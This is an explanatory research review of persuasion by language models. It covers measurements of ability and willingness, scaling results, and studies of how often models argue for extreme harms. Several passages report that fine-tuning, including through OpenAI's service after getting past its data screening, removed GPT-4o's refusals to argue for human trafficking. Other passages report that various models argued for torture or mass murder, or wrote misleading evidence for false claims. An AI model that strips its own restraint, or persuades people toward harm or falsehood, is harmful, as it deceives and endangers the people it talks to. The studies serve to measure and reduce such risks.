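# Persuasive ability beneath safety training in language models, and what fine-tuning does to the restraint

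## What is the difference between a model that can persuade and one that will?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. A conversation with one can change what a person believes or does. Developers train their models to refuse some kinds of persuasion, such as recruiting for a terrorist group or talking someone into violence. A model with that training may still be good at persuading people. Ability and willingness are easy to confuse because a model that refuses to argue produces no argument to judge.

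In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to persuade simulated users to agree with statements in favour of human trafficking. GPT-4o refused in 32 percent of its replies and argued the case in 67 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model, training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. The copy argued the case every time.

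Fine-tuning changed how often the model argued. It is very unlikely to have taught the model how to write such an argument, since GPT-4o already did so two times in three. Whether the fine-tuned copy was more or less convincing than the original is unknown, because the "user" was another language model and the researchers recorded attempts to persuade, not changes of mind.

### Persuasion, manipulation and restraint

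Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example through deception, false urgency or guilt. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny.

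The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of AI risks, describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. For example, someone may know that an app is making them feel guilty for leaving, and stay anyway. This is manipulation if the test is whether their reasoning was weakened, but perhaps not if the test is whether they were aware of the influence.

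Neither definition depends on the goal. Lying to someone to get them to stop smoking is manipulation, even though the goal is good. A model can also argue for a dreadful act honestly and with good sources, without manipulating anyone. A developer who wants a model to avoid harmful persuasion therefore has to address harmful goals and manipulative methods separately.

Persuasive ability is how far a model moves people's beliefs or behaviour when it tries, measured against a control group. Willingness is how often it attempts persuasion or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers usually call this "propensity", and neither word implies that the model wants anything. Restraint is the trained tendency to refuse or hold back from harmful persuasion. Ideally, it lowers willingness on harmful topics and leaves it unchanged on others. Kowal and colleagues did find that every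 model they compared would argue whatever it was told to on harmless topics.

Ability and willingness can combine in four ways:

- **Able and willing.** GPT-4 held three-turn conversations with people who believed a conspiracy theory, in an experiment with 2,190 participants. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the effect was still there two months later.
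- **Willing but weak.** Claude Instant 1.2, a small early model from Anthropic, wrote the arguments that researchers asked for, but these changed opinions significantly less than those of its larger successors, according to a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*.
- **Able but unwilling.** GPT-4o is probably an example in the conversations about trafficking where it refused, given what it wrote in the others.
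- **Weak and unwilling.** Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused almost every request to promote violence, trafficking or torture. It may belong here. It may equally belong with the able models, because its refusals left no argument to try out on anyone.

The Llama case shows why a model's ability can't be judged from its refusals. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that an unused ability can look exactly like a missing one if one compares only what models do. Looking inside the model helps only partly. Models also decline questions because they lack the knowledge to answer, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) traces those refusals and safety refusals to a largely shared pattern of internal activity, with differences between the two layered on top.

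### How a model comes to refuse

Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Those examples include sales copy, sermons, propaganda and court speeches. The resulting base model does not reliably answer requests. If asked for an argument, it may write one or continue with a list of further questions.

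Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining to shape the model's behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, followed by training on preferences or rewards. In the common version, people compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score replies, and the developer trains the main model to produce higher-scoring replies. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

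Developers often mix safety training into the two steps before it, although most descriptions put it last. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes one such mix in unusual detail. In the supervised step, harmful requests paired with refusals made up about a tenth of the training signal. Harmless requests, many of them worded to resemble the harmful ones, made up 16 percent, and ordinary instructions made up the rest. The model then wrote several answers to each safety prompt, and another model labelled them. The researchers paired these answers, preferring a refusal to an unsafe answer when the request was harmful and a helpful answer to a refusal when it was harmless. Without the second kind of pair, a model can learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

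Comparing base models with their finished versions shows how much of the restraint comes from post-training. On a multilingual set of hostile prompts, where a lower score is safer, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 19.8 and Meta's finished version scored 0.8. Post-training also made the model more useful, raising its instruction-following score from 9.8 to 74.9. The pattern has exceptions, such as the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which already refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts in one test. Developers can also add safety data earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes adding it between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and reports that the gain in safety lasted through later instruction training.

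### Who can train it further

A finished model is not finished for good. Anyone with access to it can fine-tune it, and access comes in two forms.

With a hosted fine-tuning service, the company keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer gets to use the altered copy. OpenAI and Tinker both run such services (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*). The company can inspect uploads and refuse some of them. OpenAI did screen training data for harmful content, but Kowal and colleagues got past the screening and used OpenAI's own service to produce an unrestrained copy of GPT-4o.

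An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Fine-tuning it takes some skill and suitable hardware, but the user doesn't have to go through a company to do it. The developer also cannot take back downloaded copies.

Cost used to be a barrier of its own, since ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that expense. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix as it is and learns a small correction to add to it. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026):

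W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix and α sets the strength of the correction. B is tall and narrow, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. Their product is as large as W₀, but there are far fewer numbers to learn. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. For the whole of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an adapter of 37.7 million, roughly one for every 4,600. It did about as well as full fine-tuning on the tests used. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but people who could never afford that can still change the restraint a developer adds at the end of the process.

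### Measuring the two

A model's ability to persuade has to be measured on people. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with the model or join a control group, and everyone rates the claim again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the day's news or being asked twice should move both groups equally. If agreement rises by 10 points among those who talked with the model and by 3 in the control group, the model's effect is 7 points. Some experiments also include human persuaders for comparison. In one experiment, 1,242 participants answered trivia questions, and AI systems shifted their beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders.

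The measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided information to read, so their figures measure what a conversation with the model adds to slanted reading. The same model will tend to get a larger number in an experiment whose control group reads nothing relevant.

Researchers can measure a model's willingness to persuade from transcripts alone, without human subjects. They give the model a persuasive task, collect its replies and sort them, usually with another language model as the judge. They need more than two categories because a model may neither refuse nor argue. Qwen3-32B often did this: told to promote a crime, it would talk about how investigators study that crime. A count of refusals alone would have missed this, so the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues built, separates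 attempts, refusals and replies that make no attempt. To learn how a model persuades, researchers count tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false claims of urgency. These counts can't replace a measurement of ability either. Google DeepMind's manipulation study, with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

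Ability and restraint are measured largely on different topics. Evidence about ability comes from policy questions, trivia, health and money, because no ethics board would approve a trial that tries to talk real people into violence. Evidence about restraint comes largely from topics where such trials would be unethical. A claim that a model could persuade people of something terrible if it tried therefore assumes that results from the first set of topics carry over to the second.

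### Uncovering an ability or teaching one

When a fine-tuned copy of a model does something that the original did not, the training may have uncovered an ability that was already present or taught a new one. The difference matters because uncovering an ability takes little effort. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn out abilities that developers had not suspected, sometimes long after a model's release.

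Donoway and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart by measuring how much a model has to learn. Before each training example, one records how badly the model predicts the correct answer, expressed in bits. From that one subtracts the average error that the fully trained model still makes on fresh examples. The sum over all n examples is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)], for i = 1 to n

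In this formula, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i−1 examples, and ℓ is its error on the next example, which has question xᵢ and answer yᵢ. L_test(θ*) is the final model's error. Suppose two models both start at an error of 1 bit per answer and end at 0.1. One gets there after five examples and absorbs 4.5 bits. The other stays at 1 bit for 5,000 examples before it improves, and absorbs 4,500 bits. The second model had much more to learn, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

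Experiments support the idea that bringing out an ability a model already has takes little training. *Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of weights trained. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), 1,000 examples were enough to produce strong step-by-step reasoning, which the paper attributes to the model having already learned to reason in pre-training.

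The line between a model that can persuade and one that will is blurred. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a model as it learned the code numbers of medical terms, and found that it learned fastest the codes of which it already had partial knowledge. Much of the effect of fine-tuning on persuasion may likewise come from improving arguments the model could already make to some extent.

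A similar test works for behaviour that a model is capable of but rarely shows, which is closer to the question of restraint. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run computer code, a habit that only a very large search through possible prompts had revealed. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards this habit while letting only 5 percent of the adapter's weights change, and the habit reached 64 percent of the level that training the whole adapter produced. The figure was zero for two behaviours that the same search had never found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The contrast disappeared when the whole adapter could change, since a model will learn nearly any behaviour with enough training. How little training a behaviour took is therefore much better evidence about the original model than the mere fact that a fine-tuned copy shows it.

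*Bits That Count* tested tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension but not persuasion, and some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can raise persuasive ability as well as release it. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which special post-training made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one, or more so. To find out whether fine-tuning made GPT-4o's unrestrained copy more persuasive, researchers would need to have both models argue for the same harmless claims in front of real people. If both changed opinions equally, the fine-tuning did little more than remove a refusal, and anyone able to pay for a small adapter could do the same.

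## Do larger and newer models persuade people more?

Larger models persuade people more when all of them have had the same post-training. Researchers have not found a reliable link between size and persuasive ability among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way. The difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

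*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the main evidence, which comes from three survey experiments. UK adults rated a political statement before and after a text conversation about it with a language model instructed to persuade them towards one side. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions on political issues. They had 76,977 participants, counting people again each time they took part, and the version later published in *Science* puts the number of individuals at 42,357. The main estimates are the same in both versions.

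The control group had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effect includes what a short text alone would have done, which the researchers measured separately. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved readers 6.9 points and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. A short text therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

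### What more computing power adds

Researchers often measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into pre-training. Compute grows with the number of weights in the model and with the amount of text it learns from. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line between a model's persuasive effect and the logarithm of its compute:

effect = a + b · log₁₀(compute)

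Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The leading models of early 2025 had an average effect of 10.6 points, so the line predicts 10.6 + b points for a model with ten times their compute and 10.6 + 2b points for one with a hundred times.

| Models used to fit the line | Gain per tenfold increase, in points (95% interval) | Predicted effect at 10 times the compute | Predicted effect at 100 times |
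|---|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Open models with identical chat training | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | +0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The researchers made the forecast only for all models together. The other predictions come from applying the same arithmetic to their other two slopes. Even the steepest slope implies a gain of less than four points from a hundred times the compute.

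The estimate for open models is the cleanest because the researchers trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in post-training could not explain differences in persuasion. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the largest had used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. None had gone through a company's safety training.

The models post-trained by their developers show no clear trend with size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 moved them 9.1, although both are thought to be considerably larger. The interval around the slope is wide because there were few such models, they covered a much narrower range of compute, and companies keep the sizes of several of them secret. The interval's upper end, 1.85, would match the slope for the open models. When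 the researchers compared the two slopes directly, they found a difference of 1.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, but its interval ran from 0.11 to 2.72.

There is good evidence that safety-trained models persuade people, but the evidence that larger ones are more persuasive than smaller ones is much weaker, and weaker than people often suggest.

The experiments also do not show that safety training weakens the link between a model's size or newness and its persuasiveness, because a developer's post-training also changes style, reply length, accuracy and much else. Refusals are unlikely to explain a weaker link, since ordinary political topics seldom trigger them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had seven commercial models argue about immigration and the minimum wage. The models agreed to do so in every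 conversation of the first experiment. In the second, a Claude model declined once and discussed both sides instead. Conspiracy theories do trigger refusals in at least one model, GPT-5.2, which almost always refused to promote them when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a stronger trend. In an experiment on nine controversial topics, a model's general capability correlated strongly with its success at changing people's opinions. But general capability depends on post-training as well as scale, so persuasiveness could still correlate only weakly with compute.

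### Why single messages stopped improving

In 2024 the best available evidence suggested that making models even larger would barely make them more persuasive. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages about ten US policy issues. They then randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to a model's message, a human's message or no message. A model of average size moved its readers' views by 5.8 points. The largest models available, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion weights.

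The fitted line rose 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. That looks steeper than the result for conversations, although weights and compute are different measures. Much of the increase seems to have come from the smallest models. The researchers scored each message out of three for whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged two or less persuaded nobody, and small models were more likely to score badly. Once the researchers took these scores into account, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure.

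Holding a conversation is harder for a model than writing a 200-word message, because it has to answer objections it couldn't have planned for and keep finding new facts. This may be why larger models were still more persuasive in the 2025 experiments among models that could all hold a conversation, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### What post-training adds

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 moved people 3.5 points more than the one released in August 2024. On their trend line for all models, a gain that size would take roughly 160 times as much compute. They assumed that the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, but could not see what OpenAI had changed. The share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was also 12.5 points lower for the newer version.

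The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on conversations that had changed people's minds. The other used a reward model trained to predict from a conversation how far the participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

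Supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, though it did increase persuasion in another experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Choosing replies with the reward model added an average of 2.3 points to two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion weights, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

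The gain came from selecting among replies that the small Llama model could already write, since the reward model did not change Llama's weights. Llama's usual replies do not reveal this persuasive ability, even though refusals are not suppressing it.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. Their own system doesn't quite prove this, because the reward model that chose Llama's replies was a copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. We still don't know whether a small model could choose replies as well as it writes them.

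Reward-model selection increased persuasion much less in commercial models, adding an average of 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 points. Their replies may be too similar for selection to make much difference. Among the Llama models, selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points without changing persuasion.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

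In a more recent comparison, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in all. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so a gain of 20 points means 20 more supporters in every hundred people. It can't be compared directly with 20 points on a scale of agreement.

In August, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the same policy, and a placebo group watched something unrelated to politics. The chatbots persuaded 20.3 people in every hundred and the video 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots persuaded 13.6 in every hundred, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so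 the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, far more than fits into a short video. The chatbots' advantage is therefore per person reached, and is weak evidence of whether chatbots or advertisements would do more for a campaign with a fixed budget. Advertisements also reach people who never asked to hear an argument.

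Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 the least, with models from OpenAI and Google mostly in between. Because Grok 4 was in both experiments, it can serve as a rough baseline for measuring progress. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 trailed Grok 4 by 1 point in August, while its successor GPT-5 led by nearly 4 in November. Claude's lead grew from about 3 points with Sonnet 4 to 6 with Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9.

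The newer models improved on their predecessors on this measure, but the evidence is only suggestive. It comes from subtracting published averages, whose margins of error are large enough to explain much of the change. In November the chatbots also argued against whatever view the participant already held, which they had not done in August.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compares the models with stronger human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, each with an AI system, a human persuader or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

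The human side included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone argued about and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The top prize was £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the 0 to 100 scale | AI's lead over them |
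|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

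The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. The stakes were small, and persuading people to make a large or regular donation might be harder.

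The AI systems' effect of about 13 points is slightly above the 11.8 that GPT-4o reached in the 2025 experiments. But the conversations that produced the 13-point effect were longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and every model was told to use the strategy that had worked best before, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive. The comparison between models and people has become much clearer since 2025.

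### Why volume of information matters

Models seem to persuade largely by supplying many facts, or statements that look like facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than no strategy, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

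The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion, and density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment. Density also helps explain the post-training results, since reward-model selection added about one claim per conversation in the Llama models that it made more persuasive.

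In the 2026 contest, AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. As a stronger test, Hackenburg and colleagues held one group of AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies they ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was still only as persuasive as they were. Shorter and slower messages also have effects besides changing the number of facts, such as giving the listener more time to think of objections.

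Chen and colleagues found a more serious exception. Instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 supporters per hundred. Across almost 4,800 conversations, citing named sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. Such suggestions may persuade people, or chatbots may be more likely to make them to people who are already changing their minds. Supplying many facts is probably a good general strategy that some newer models either carry out badly or no longer need to be told to use.

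Much of the information the models give is wrong. In 2025 an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 percent of all claims accurate. The rate dropped when models were told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62 percent with that instruction and 78 percent without it. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose the combinations of model, instructions and training that they expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed by 26.1 (26.5 in the preprint). About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

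The false claims appear to be a by-product of making so many claims, and they don't appear to make the model more convincing. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People also don't seem to notice the errors. In the 2026 contest, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. People can't properly weigh the reasons a model gives when nearly a third are false and they can't tell which, even though making many factual claims may make the model look like a rational persuader.

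### Outside the experiments

All of these participants were paid. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, but they had still signed up for a survey and set time aside for it. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for the absence of people who would never agree to such a conversation.

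The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original change. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. It is remarkable that a brief conversation still shifts opinions by nearly 2 points most of a year later, but anyone planning to sway an election would need to hold the conversation close to polling day or repeat it.

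Holding people's attention may be the greatest obstacle to persuading them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion shifted support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21.

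Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The result is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but it covers only one policy and doesn't separate how persuasive the hidden arguments were from how often the chatbot had a chance to make them. If people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, it will have little effect on their views, however persuasive it is.

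Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, is more cautious and says only that turning the ability into real influence may be harder. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than the field experiment, since a successful covert campaign would be difficult to detect and a shift of a point or two is hard to separate from everything else that moves public opinion.

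The attention problem limits a persuasive model more in some uses than in others. Kalla's chatbot could try to persuade users only after they mentioned economic policy, whereas a shopper who asks an AI sales assistant which phone to buy has already raised the relevant subject.

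## What harmful persuasion do safety-trained models refuse?

There is no kind of harmful persuasion that every safety-trained model refuses. On topics such as mass murder and child abuse, the leading models of late 2025 ranged from almost never arguing in favor of the harm to doing so about nine times in ten. A model may also refuse to help a user commit a crime but, under different instructions, try to persuade a user to commit the same crime.

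### How the test works

Much of the evidence comes from the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures models' willingness to persuade, not their ability. Kowal and colleagues built it from 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial political and social questions, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns. The last category, called extreme topics, covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture.

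In each conversation, the tested model is told to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, of a statement. The user's starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100, so it always begins opposed. The conversation lasts only three rounds, because in longer ones the models drift to other subjects or start flattering the user, and attempts to persuade become rarer. Another model checks each of the tested model's messages for a refusal, and a separate judge model decides whether the message is an attempt to persuade. The figures used to compare models come from the first round.

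To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand. The judge agreed with their majority vote 84 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66, which implies chance agreement of about 53 percent and means the judge's agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The sample excluded plain refusals and overrepresented unusual messages, so the judge probably does better on ordinary conversations. On extreme topics, agreement was 77 percent.

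The researchers also tried five judges on the same GPT-4o conversations about extreme topics. The measured share of persuasion attempts ranged from 56 to 65 percent depending on the judge, and from 57 to 74 percent when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user. The choice of judge could therefore explain a ten-point gap between two models, but not a fifty-point gap.

### Refusing to help but agreeing to persuade

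GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 conversations on extreme topics. When the user instead asked directly for help with the act each topic involved, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests.

The two versions differ in where the harmful goal comes from, as well as in the kind of help requested. In the direct version the user wants to do harm, whereas in the persuasion version the harmful goal is in the model's instructions and the user objects to it. GPT-4o may have learned to refuse users with bad intentions, and the persuasion version has no such user. Whichever difference matters more, a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe on all of these topics.

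GPT-4o's restraint was also uneven within the extreme category, and no obvious principle explains the differences. In the run that produced the trafficking figures, it argued for torture in 91 percent of its replies, for physical violence in 83 percent and for mass murder in 48 percent.

Other models released by mid-2025 varied just as much. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly every request about trafficking, violence or torture. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for extreme acts about 30 percent of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on most topics. Kowal and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less restrained. GPT-4o-mini fits that pattern, but Claude Opus 4 was less restrained than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

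Refusals were much rarer outside the extreme category. Only o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused any requests on controversial subjects or on undermining human control of AI. These three and Llama 3.1 8B also refused some of the conspiracy theories.

### The next generation of models

In February 2026, the same team published results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026). They found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped arguing for extreme acts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them unless it reasoned for longer before replying, which users and developers can set it to do.

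| Model | Attempts to persuade on extreme topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, at any reasoning setting | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, at any reasoning setting | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade users clearly more often than its predecessor at the low reasoning setting but less often at the high setting, so Kowal and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini got worse holds only at the low setting. Longer reasoning may help the model recognise what it is being told to do, though the experiment doesn't test this. The wording of the instructions mattered less. When the researchers removed two sentences of context and encouragement, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade the user 75 percent of the time.

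Google's models showed no steady trend in restraint, which rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and faster model, was more restrained than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas in the previous generation the Flash models were less restrained than the Pro models.

Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 3 Pro sounds more reassuring. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers sent a similar, earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, and overtly harmful replies were rare. Both results can be right, because the testers wrote their own prompts and counted overtly harmful replies, whereas Kowal and colleagues gave the model a persuasive goal and counted every attempt to pursue it. GPT-4o also did very well on one kind of test and badly on another.

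### Declining without saying no

The newest results concern lies and confidence tricks rather than violence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) evaluated fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine automated tests of persuasion. In one game, the model plays a con artist seeking a donation from a simulated target. In another, it must trick the target into saying a secret word. Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every round of the first game and every round of the second.

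One test prompts models to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of defending it. The share of requests that models declined, by refusal or correction, ranged from 12 percent for LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 to 84 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models tended to decline more often.

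These tests score a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a persuasive model that often refuses can look unpersuasive. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that defended the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced its simulated reader 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across models. Part of that lead may be because GPT-5.6 Sol mainly agreed to defend the easier falsehoods. The reader was also a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and people may be harder to fool. Still, the result is good evidence that a strong persuader can score low on a manipulation test. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first or second on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, and last or second to last on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

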